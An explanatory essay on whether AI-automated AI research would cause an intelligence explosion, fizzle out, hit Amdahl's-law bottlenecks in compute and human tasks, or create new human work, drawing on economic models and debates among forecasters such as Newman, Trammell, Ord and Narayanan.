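Chan and colleagues also point out that existing estimates of r are based on the compute needed to train a model, not the compute needed to run copies of it. Nobody knows whether research is equally effective at reducing both, so r could be higher or lower than estimated.

These estimates don't justify confidence in either scenario. Davidson and Houlden, whose simulation used a median starting value of 1.2 for r, think returns are probably high enough to keep progress from slowing back down early. That is a reasonable reading of the paper counts, but someone who gives more weight to the growth of compute can just as reasonably put r below 1.

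### How an acceleration could run out

A fizzle could also begin as an explosion. The examples so far treat λ and β as constants, but Cunningham and colleagues let the strength of the feedback change over time. They measure it as the percentage by which the speed of software improvement, dA/dt, rises when software quality rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if this percentage is above 1% and fizzles if it is below. If it starts above 1% and later falls below, progress accelerates and then fizzles, which they call a "growth spurt".

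They discuss several ways this could happen. One is that AI becomes more capable while another input fails to keep up, such as human judgement, data, or the compute for training models, running them or testing ideas. These shortages are central to the Amdahl's law scenario. On data, they cite the reply that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage might not stop that progress.

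AI might also improve some parts of the software and not others. For example, a training process might have two necessary steps that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for the first step by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A further tenfold improvement in that step reduces the total only to 50.5. Improving only the first step can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient.

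Some parts of the software may also be close to a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, their efficiency can double only once more. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further, so the average improvement can be large even when the parts that AI is best at improving have little left to gain.

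Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check. Confirming that a model runs faster takes little time, but finding out whether a new model design is better may require an expensive training run. If the areas that are easy to check also have little room for improvement, AI could produce a year of impressive savings followed by a slowdown. They want to know which types of algorithm AI-assisted research has improved most, because that would show how likely this outcome is.

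The last possibility is a narrow acceleration. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, not at law, medicine or managing a factory. AI systems could become superhuman at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to check, while progress elsewhere stayed slow for lack of data. This would be an explosion inside the company but closer to a fizzle in most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that abilities gained in the narrow fields might eventually spread to the others.

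None of these reasons is well established. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a short note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any of them "overwhelming" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR labels the note an unpolished update that doesn't necessarily represent its view. Whitfill also co-produced the estimates of r, so he knows their weaknesses well. But he and Cunningham don't predict that progress will accelerate. In the paper's rough calculation, current feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

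### Feedback through hardware and the economy

All these arguments for a fizzle concern software improving itself with a fixed stock of compute. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) ask what happens when that stock can grow in response to better AI. Better AI can speed up research in several sectors at once, including the research that makes better chips. It can also raise economic output, some of which pays for more computing power and data. Each of these feedback loops might fade on its own, but together they can offset diminishing returns.

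An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware makes research in that field 0.7% faster and research in the other 0.4% faster. If one field is fixed, progress in the other fizzles, because each 1% improvement speeds up research by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, research in each becomes 1.1% faster. Research then speeds up by a larger percentage than the technology improves, so progress in both accelerates.

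Davidson and colleagues generalise this to any number of sectors. They arrange the percentages in a table, or matrix, with an entry for each sector's effect on the growth of every other sector. Growth accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network as a whole amplifies an improvement, is greater than 1. In the example above, it is 1.1. Because this condition for explosive growth applies to the network, each sector doesn't have to meet it separately.

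Cunningham and colleagues apply this rule to a model in which AI raises income and income pays for compute and data. With r as the strength of the software loop at constant compute, their condition amounts to:

r + F + G > 1

F is the feedback in which better AI raises income, income pays for more training compute and data, and these improve AI further. G is the feedback in which better software raises income, and income pays for more of the compute that researchers use to run experiments and automated staff. If AI has no effect on income, F and G are zero and the condition is again r > 1. With r at 0.7, as in the worked example, F and G would have to add up to more than 0.3.

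Income here can mean a country's output or the revenue of a single AI company. The loop already operates in the second sense, since AI companies buy more chips with their revenue. It is much less clear whether the loop is strong enough. Checking the condition requires five more quantities, such as how much income rises when AI becomes more capable, and the condition assumes that compute and data grow one-for-one with income.

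Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, conclude from this model that an explosion is possible in principle even if some research tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of both hardware and software research advances fast enough. They also say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

The wider loops are also slower, because they depend on new chip factories and data centres. If r is below 1 and the wider loops are strong, software progress might surge after full automation, fade over the next year or two, and then pick up again as the new hardware arrives.

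## The Amdahl's law scenario and the bottlenecks it names

In the Amdahl's law scenario, AI might find improvements easily, but overall progress would still depend on the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. This differs from a fizzle, in which progress slows because improvements become too hard to find.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the original argument in 1967, about machines with many processors. Some steps of a program have to run one after another, so extra processors speed up only the rest. Engineers now write his rule as:

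speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a 100-day research project tenfold (f = 0.8, s = 10). The other 20% still takes 20 days and the rest now takes 8, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. If AI can speed up 95% of the work, the limit is 20.

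| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI faster at the tasks it already does soon stops helping, so a company that wants a very large speed-up has to extend AI to nearly all of the research. The dispute is over how much of that research AI will remain unable to do, and for how long.

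### Why the ceiling might be low

The *AI 2027* forecast assumed that AI would eventually make AI research 2,000 times as fast. Steve Newman, who co-wrote CSET's workshop report, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that even a small task that AI can't accelerate would prevent this speedup. By Amdahl's formula, AI would have to speed up at least 99.95% of the work.

Newman thinks AI research is too varied for that. Besides designing and running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test how new models behave. Fields such as law or business planning may each need their own training data and experts to judge the results. He imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no help with the last 10, at least 1% of the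 work stays at its old speed, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

This is a good argument against a 2,000-fold speed-up, but not against an intelligence explosion. At 100 times the current pace, a year of progress would take less than four days. Progress stays manageable in the Amdahl's law scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, so the share of the work that AI can't speed up has to be much larger than 1%, perhaps a fifth or a half.

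*AI 2027* had already answered a version of the objection. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace of progress, because researchers would learn more from each one. Amdahl's formula leaves this out because it assumes the work stays the same. Newman accepted that good choices can make up for some slow steps, but he doubted that this works for every bottleneck. He also expected good judgement about experiments to be one of the last skills AI acquires.

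Ryan Greenblatt made a more damaging reply in the comments, which was that *AI 2027* defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Another comment added that such a system would do even its worst tasks about 30 times as fast as a person. A third compared AI research with pure mathematics, which also involves many different kinds of work. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at a thousand times human speed, would not be held up by any task, because the originals could already do all of them. Any bottleneck at that stage would have to be something other than labour, such as compute.

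In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because a system without weak spots is much harder to build than he had supposed. He still had doubts about messy tasks (those with vague goals or results that are hard to measure) and about whether such speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts.

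Eli Lifland expected AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman did. A coding project that takes a person months has few intermediate results that a computer can check, so training AI to do it may be about as hard as training AI to do vaguer work. If he is right, there may be no final group of tasks that is much harder to automate than the rest. Newman instead concluded from the same point that even a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level AI. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed more about how long it would take to reach full automation than about what would happen afterward.

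Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a more detailed account of what might be hard to automate in *State of play of AI progress* (2025). In his experience, researchers make progress by exploring data, building intuitions and sometimes starting an expensive training run on a hunch. While training the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He expects AI to be very good at trial and error towards a narrow numerical target, which makes existing models somewhat better, but he doubts that this leads to ideas like the one behind GPT-3.

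Lambert also expects companies to be reluctant to give automated researchers large amounts of scarce compute, since most of their compute goes to fairly safe improvements for the next model. He argues that if extra research compute produced runaway progress, companies would put research ahead of serving their customers.

One reader replied that *AI 2027* is consistent with much of this. In that forecast, automating coding makes research only about five times as fast, though the reader thought a threefold speedup more likely. The forecast's larger speedups come later, from AI that can also do the messy work. Lambert's evidence describes how people worked in 2025, so it doesn't show how long AI will remain bad at that work. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI already predicts better than experts which research ideas will succeed.

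Economists have a version of Amdahl's law in which a research team can adjust. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in 2024 which factors are complementary to intelligence and become limiting when intelligence is very high. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, tries to answer this question with a model in which research needs many kinds of task and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In his main examples, a third of the budget goes to machines and other equipment and two-thirds to people. He then supposes that AI becomes infinitely good at some of the tasks.

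| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of the original budget spent on everything else | Limit by Amdahl's law | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

Each of Jones's limits is the square of the corresponding Amdahl limit. When the machine tasks become free, research gets 1.5 times as fast because they no longer delay it. The team can also move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which gives each of them 1.5 times as much funding and speeds up research by another factor of 1.5. This squaring depends on the bottleneck strength Jones chose for these examples, and stronger bottlenecks would lower the limits.

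The extra factor also depends on whether money can speed up the remaining tasks. Jones expects AI to accelerate pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, and to make much less difference in particle physics or drug development, where experiments matter more. AI research resembles software design in how its staff spend their days, but it is more like particle physics if progress depends on a few huge training runs.

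### Compute for experiments

A company short of compute can have its researchers think harder about each experiment, and one short of researchers can run more experiments with less thought. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing.

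The standard formula for the combined research input, F, is:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If we set K and L to 1 at the start, γ is also compute's share of research spending. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes:

F = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L)

This is Amdahl's law, with labour's share of spending as f and the growth in labour as s. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of spending, and automation multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Research input then rises only 1.5-fold, and more labour could not raise it further. It would rise 4.6-fold if σ were 1, and 20-fold if σ were 2.58, where it could keep growing as labour increased.

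*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, compute caps research input, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

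To estimate σ, they collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They asked how far companies had shifted towards compute in response, and got opposite answers depending on what they assumed researchers need.

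In the first version, any compute is useful for research. Companies increased their compute per employee by much more than the change in relative prices, and the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute and researchers then look like good substitutes, and an explosion is possible if r is high enough.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computation got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on experiments, as we would expect if nothing else could replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, hiring more researchers without running more near-frontier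 experiments would not improve algorithms any faster.

The data don't support much confidence in either number. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first version has better data but fails a check. If researchers could use any compute equally well, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely.

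The main reply to the compute bottleneck is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale reliably hold at full scale, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the compute it would need for one large one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small scales, and that further research might improve the methods. But they think researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, and that nobody has enough data to settle the question.

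Whitfill and Wu's second version allows researchers to predict large results from small experiments. If their ability to do this is fixed, research goes faster but the ceiling remains. To escape it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at these predictions for as long as the explosion lasted.

AI might also get more out of each experiment by choosing it more carefully. In the debate on Newman's post, one commenter guessed that the median employee of an AI company uses compute about ten times less effectively than the best. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap, or two factors of ten, would get 100 times as much out of the same chips. This figure extrapolates from a guess, and the commenter asked whether the ceiling on research taste could really be so high.

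In both replies, large experiments become almost unnecessary. But if some flaws appear only in a full-sized model, the company still has to run large experiments to find them. Better choices and predictions would reduce the number of large experiments. Once everything else is fast, though, even a few unavoidable ones would limit the speed of research.

### Time that extra researchers can't save

Some delays would remain even if compute were unlimited. According to Chan and colleagues, training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every new generation needs such a run, each generation will take at least that long, even if AI does the rest of the research instantly.

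Research is also sequential. A researcher has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next, and a training run consists of many steps that each start from the last. Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that growth models have overlooked this. The usual equations allow for researchers getting in each other's way, but doubling the number of researchers still always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so with enough researchers, progress could be arbitrarily fast.

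Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this work at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research input equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results.

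Whether full automation leads to an explosion then depends partly on how quickly this technology improves. The cases in the table assume that r is high enough for an explosion in the usual models.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research labour and other inputs | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Slower than those inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion, but a slower one |
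| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating |

Automated researchers can start with the same knowledge, read each other's experiment logs and join a project without training, so Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-off increase in how many can usefully work together. However, copies of the same model today tend to make the same mistakes. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could make the copies more varied, and each copy could become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

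Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion in technology, and he doesn't claim that these limits will prevent or even delay it. He argues that we can't infer from past rates of progress how many researchers could work in parallel, because until now researchers have usually been the bottleneck. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

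A minimum time for each round of research also affects the mathematics of an explosion. The equation in the 17-month example treats improvement as continuous, and it gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead models improvement as separate rounds, in which one AI system builds a better one, which then builds the next. He calls the length of a round the "generation time".

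Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before it. The rounds must therefore shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Even small, diminishing improvements can add up to infinity if the rounds shrink fast enough. But if every round takes at least a day, no finite improvement per round is large enough.

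Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on chips whose speed they double in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, the chips become infinitely fast after four years. But if each doubling takes at least three months, the chips are only 32 times their original speed after four years. Their speed then doubles every three months, reaching 512 times the original a year later.

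A minimum round length therefore rules out infinite progress, which hardly anyone expected, but it doesn't guarantee a manageable pace. Growth can keep accelerating even when every round takes the same time, for example if one round doubles capability, the next quadruples it and the next multiplies it by 16. Progress stays slow only if the rounds are long and each brings a modest gain.

Ord considers it quite plausible that research would accelerate while automation shortens each round, then grow at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he thought AI research by AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible.

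Chan and colleagues point out that a company can also make progress by continuing to train the same model instead of training a new one from scratch, and that more efficient training shortens the wait. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a result that used to take 90 days of training takes nine.

The quickest kinds of improvement may also run out first. Ord compares rounds of improvement that last decades, such as replacing the machines that print chips, with rounds that last months, such as improving the first stage of training, or seconds, such as redesigning the software around a model. An AI could complete thousands of the fastest rounds in a day, but Ord doubts that a model could improve itself very far by rewriting only the software around it. If an important ability requires a new model, a company still has to wait for a training run to get it.

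### Tasks that AI cannot do

Some tasks may be beyond AI, however much compute or time it has. Amdahl's formula treats the share of such tasks as constant, but that share falls as AI improves. Each time the share left to people halves, the limit on the speed-up doubles, for example from 5 times when people do a fifth of the work to 10 times when they do a tenth. If AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, the speed-up never levels off at any of these limits.

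Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how quickly is quickly enough. In his model, people always keep some share of the tasks, h, which shrinks towards zero as software improves. AI can be as abundant as we like, but it can't raise the total amount of research above:

L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. With σ at 0.5, the limit is L/h². If people are needed for a tenth of the tasks (h = 0.1), AI can raise research output to at most 100 times what the researchers could do alone, and if they are needed for a hundredth, to 10,000 times. The share is squared for much the same reason as in Jones's model. People freed from the automated tasks can all work on the remaining ones.

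As AI learns new tasks, this limit rises, but the next improvement also gets harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, the limit has to rise faster than the difficulty. The cost of running AI on tasks it can already do must also fall fast enough to provide the automated labour needed to reach the higher limit. Tadepalli shows that neither kind of progress can replace the other. If AI only gets cheaper, a growing number of automated researchers are held up by the same few people, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to divide a fixed stock of compute among more tasks. The model leaves out the compute for experiments and training runs, so its conditions apply in addition to the other bottlenecks.

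An explosion could therefore begin while people still do part of the work, but for it to continue, h has to keep falling towards zero. If h stops anywhere above zero, the limit stops rising too, and progress eventually slows as ideas keep getting harder to find. With h stuck at 1% and σ at 0.5, the amount of research could first grow 10,000-fold, so progress might accelerate enormously before it slows. With h stuck at 50%, research could grow only fourfold, which is much closer to the Amdahl's law scenario.

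People might also keep a share of the work even if AI could do all of it. Ord lists several possible restrictions on automated research, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a month and rules that preserve meaningful human control. Such rules could slow progress.

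## The expanding pie scenario and the new work left to humans

In the expanding pie scenario, the list of research tasks keeps growing as work that used to be unnecessary or too minor to notice becomes essential. People can therefore hand a great deal of work to AI and still have more to do. The Amdahl's law scenario instead assumes a fixed list, which leaves humans only the tasks that AI fails to learn.

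Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings from a September 2025 LinkedIn post in which Sayash Kapoor contrasted his own view with *AI 2027*. He had set out that view in April in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay written with Arvind Narayanan, also of Princeton. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without escaping human control.

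Their essay is mainly about the wider economy, but one of its predictions also applies to research. As AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do. Steve Newman's analysis of the essay, *Lab vs. Life* (Second Thoughts), quotes their comparison with outsourcing. Anyone who has paid another firm to develop software knows that saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly large part of the effort.

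### The old list and the current list

Suppose research at a company used to consist of 100 tasks of equal size, and AI now does 90 of them. But 60 new tasks have appeared that only people can do, such as checking whether an experiment run by AI measured the right thing.

| | Old list | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks | 100 | 160 |
| Tasks AI does | 90 | 90 |
| Tasks people do | 10 | 70 |
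| Share automated | 90% | 56% |

The company could truthfully report either percentage. The first makes people look nearly redundant, although the number of tasks they do has fallen only from 100 to 70.

With σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's limit on research output is 100 times what people could do alone if they are needed for 10% of the tasks, and about five times if they are needed for 44%. The lower limit applies only if research can't proceed without the 60 new tasks.

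In the Amdahl's law scenario, people keep the ten tasks that AI can't do. That list shrinks permanently as AI learns them, and research is fully automated once AI has learned all ten. In the expanding pie scenario, AI could learn all ten and people would still have the 60 new tasks, plus any that appeared in the meantime. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to hold back progress has to say which tasks AI will fail to learn, while a defender of the expanding pie only has to expect a steady supply of new ones. No single success by AI can therefore refute the expanding pie view, but the view is also hard to test because nobody can list the new tasks in advance.

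The human workload can grow without slowing progress. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Finding the flawed environments could create new work for humans, but the company may still end up with many more usable environments than before.

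### New tasks in the wider economy

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, from a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

Their 2018 model puts tasks in order, with the newest and most complex at the top. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and the newest task is at N, so people do the tasks between them:

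human tasks = N − I

People's share of the work holds steady if new tasks are invented as fast as existing ones are automated, and shrinks if automation is faster. Nothing guarantees that the two will keep pace. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States, automation displaced workers faster in the three decades after 1987 than in the four decades before, while new tasks added work for people more slowly.

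The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the debate over AI and jobs depends on how soon AI can do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces creating new jobs are. It groups Acemoglu with Narayanan and Kapoor in a camp it calls "the patient".

Narayanan says that since the days of machine code, each new wave of tools has made programmers almost ten times as productive, yet employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold. Employment of radiologists has also grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would be nearly extinct within five years. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to their level nearly ten years ago.

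These examples are good evidence that automation doesn't have to reduce employment, but weaker evidence for the expanding pie, because employment can also grow when people want more of the same work. Cheaper translation, for instance, may lead people to translate more documents into more languages without creating any new kind of task. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, raises a further doubt. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that relied on their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that work too.

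### Decide, execute and deliver

Narayanan gave the fullest recent case for the expanding pie in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He published it as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he and Kapoor named after their essay.

Narayanan divides software work into three layers. In the "decide" layer, people find out what customers need, write a specification and plan the work. The "execute" layer is coding and debugging. In the "deliver" layer, people test and maintain the software, fit it into customers' systems, and understand it well enough to be accountable for it. AI is shrinking the execute layer, which he estimates was only about a third of the work to begin with. Even if that layer became instant, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two layers are arguably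 growing as the execute layer shrinks.

A reader of Newman's newsletter similarly reports that AI writes more than 90% of their code, but the work goes no faster because typing code was a small part of it. The software developer Willison (2026) thinks the key skill in using coding agents is instructing them confidently and then verifying that they have made the right changes. He adds that verifying doesn't always mean reading every line, so the work of verifying may not have to grow as fast as the amount of code.

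Narayanan sees effort in AI research moving from building systems to evaluating them. When a general-purpose system becomes good enough for legal work, it has to be tested in legal settings, and the same is true in journalism and every other field it enters. He doesn't think evaluation can scale easily, because each field needs its own experts and its own idea of good work. He compares the change to the move from rowing boats to engine-driven ships, where the crew no longer supplies the power but has many specialised jobs in deciding where to go and how to get there. He suggested that perhaps half the papers at a conference like his should be about evaluation, though he admitted the figure was off the cuff.

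He attributes the shift to AI being much better at verifiable tasks, where someone can readily check the result, than at unverifiable ones. His main unverifiable example is creativity, which researchers have no clear way to test.

Narayanan accepts that companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, but he argues that the phrase covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model suggests thousands of changes to a design, and an automated system keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a search for the best settings. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He thinks self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, but that AI with humanlike abilities is still a long way off.

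This is a large concession, because the feedback loop in the explosion scenario can run on efficiency alone. If AI can keep making itself more efficient without people's help, its lack of humanlike creativity might not stop an acceleration. Narayanan would then need another reason to expect the acceleration to end, such as a limit on further efficiency gains.

His position on self-improvement also seems to have changed. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, also in AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. The change may partly reflect the looser definition he used in the keynote.

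His case is strongest on software engineering, where he can cite changes that have already happened in people's work. On creativity, he calls his explanations hypotheses that need testing. He leads a team that evaluates AI agents, so he knows this work well but has an interest in it being seen as important.

### Projects that are more than their tasks

Even if AI learned every task on the current list, it might not be able to run the project those tasks belong to. Newman argues this in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, drawing on his career as a software engineer.

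An engineer who finishes one part of a large project also understands the problem slightly better, or has learned a useful trick for testing the code. Twenty such small lessons may lead the engineer to rethink the whole approach. If a company gives each part to a separate AI agent and then discards the agent's memory, nobody retains these lessons.

Larger projects also require skills that smaller ones don't. Newman and two friends built Writely, the program that became Google Docs, in about four months, or one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. His next company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years building a system to analyse huge volumes of log data. Fixing problems one at a time would have been hopeless, so engineers had to spot patterns in a month of failures and find one change that would prevent a whole category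 of them. When its largest customer left, Scalyr also had to choose a new strategy and carry it out over several years. Newman thinks he couldn't have done this work when he built Writely.

If he is right, an AI that masters small projects will let researchers attempt larger ones, where they will discover new things it can't do. He quotes an example from Nathan Lambert, whose account of AI progress was discussed under Amdahl's law. Around the launch of ChatGPT, post-training had two or three separate stages, and one or two people could manage processes that now need whole teams. Lambert had gone from ordinary researcher to something like a technical lead, who tries to predict what will delay the project. This is direct evidence that AI research acquires new kinds of human work as it advances, though the new work seems to have come from more complicated training, not from automation.

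Newman argues that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of at least 100 person-years. When he wrote in 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about two hours. He calculated that the length of these tasks would have to double about 16 times, which would take until about 2035 if each doubling took seven months, or until the early 2030s if each took four. AI might then need a few more years to become reliable. He advised against taking these dates too seriously because they all extrapolate from one graph in one study.

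AI has already covered some of that distance. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Reaching 100 person-years from there would take about 14 doublings, or a little under five years at four months per doubling.

A commenter who does research on language models doubted that the threshold applies to AI research. In their experience, an average project lasts three or four months, and even major ones, which divide easily into parts, rarely last more than nine. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate a project that would take two or three researchers three to six months. The commenter has a point about individual projects, but Lambert's description suggests that combining many projects into one new model is a much larger job than any of them.

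### How long new work stays human

The main objection to the expanding pie is that AI might learn new tasks as fast as they appear, or be able to do them from the start. The number of new tasks in human hands depends on how often they appear and how long each one stays beyond AI:

new tasks people do = new tasks per year × years until AI learns each one

If 60 new tasks appear each year and AI takes a year to learn each one, people have 60 tasks to do at any time. If AI takes a month, they have five. Faster research might also produce new tasks faster. If it produced 600 a year and AI learned each in a tenth of a year, people would still have 60. But AI would take over each task after about five weeks, and few people can learn a new speciality that quickly.

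Recent experience with coding suggests that new human work may not last long. In *How AI bottlenecks shift*, Anand S (2026) recalls that AI first couldn't write useful code, then didn't know the existing codebase, and then couldn't ship a fix on its own. Once it could, reviewing its fixes became the problem. This is one person's account, but AI is already taking over some of the reviewing. Clark reports that AI researchers increasingly use AI to write tests and check code, work that belongs to Narayanan's deliver layer. According to Toner and colleagues, companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which once required human judgement.

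AI's progress elsewhere in the economy may also be broad enough to reach work that doesn't exist yet. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes a study that drew on more than 11,000 kinds of work task. People with relevant job experience graded the output of 40 language models on the text-based ones, and the researchers found a "rising tide", a gradual improvement across many tasks. If AI improves this broadly, a task isn't especially likely to be beyond it just because it's new. But a text task that a researcher can write down is probably easier for AI than vague new work at the edge of a field.

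Companies might also try to automate new tasks in AI research sooner than new tasks elsewhere. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that companies serious about winning the AI race are all trying to automate AI research before any other job. Such a company would quickly start working to automate any task that held it up.

Defenders of the expanding pie accept that a capable enough AI would end it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), members of both camps define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Such a system would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks when machines take over old ones.

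Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies can't develop strong AGI in the lab because they would need feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. This reply works better for medicine or law than for AI research. A company that wants to automate its own research can get that feedback in the lab, by watching its staff do the work every day and trying out new models on it immediately.

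Their stronger replies are about what the new work will be like. If AI takes the easily verified tasks first, the new human work will tend to be hard to verify, and so hard to train AI to do. AI may also need supervision on tasks it can usually do. AI as Normal Technology reports that the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. People also come to understand a problem better as they work on it, and can return the next day better able to solve it, which Narayanan thinks today's AI can't do.

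These are good reasons to expect a delay before AI takes over each new task, but none shows that the delay will stay long. AI systems that learned continuously on the job would remove one of people's main advantages.

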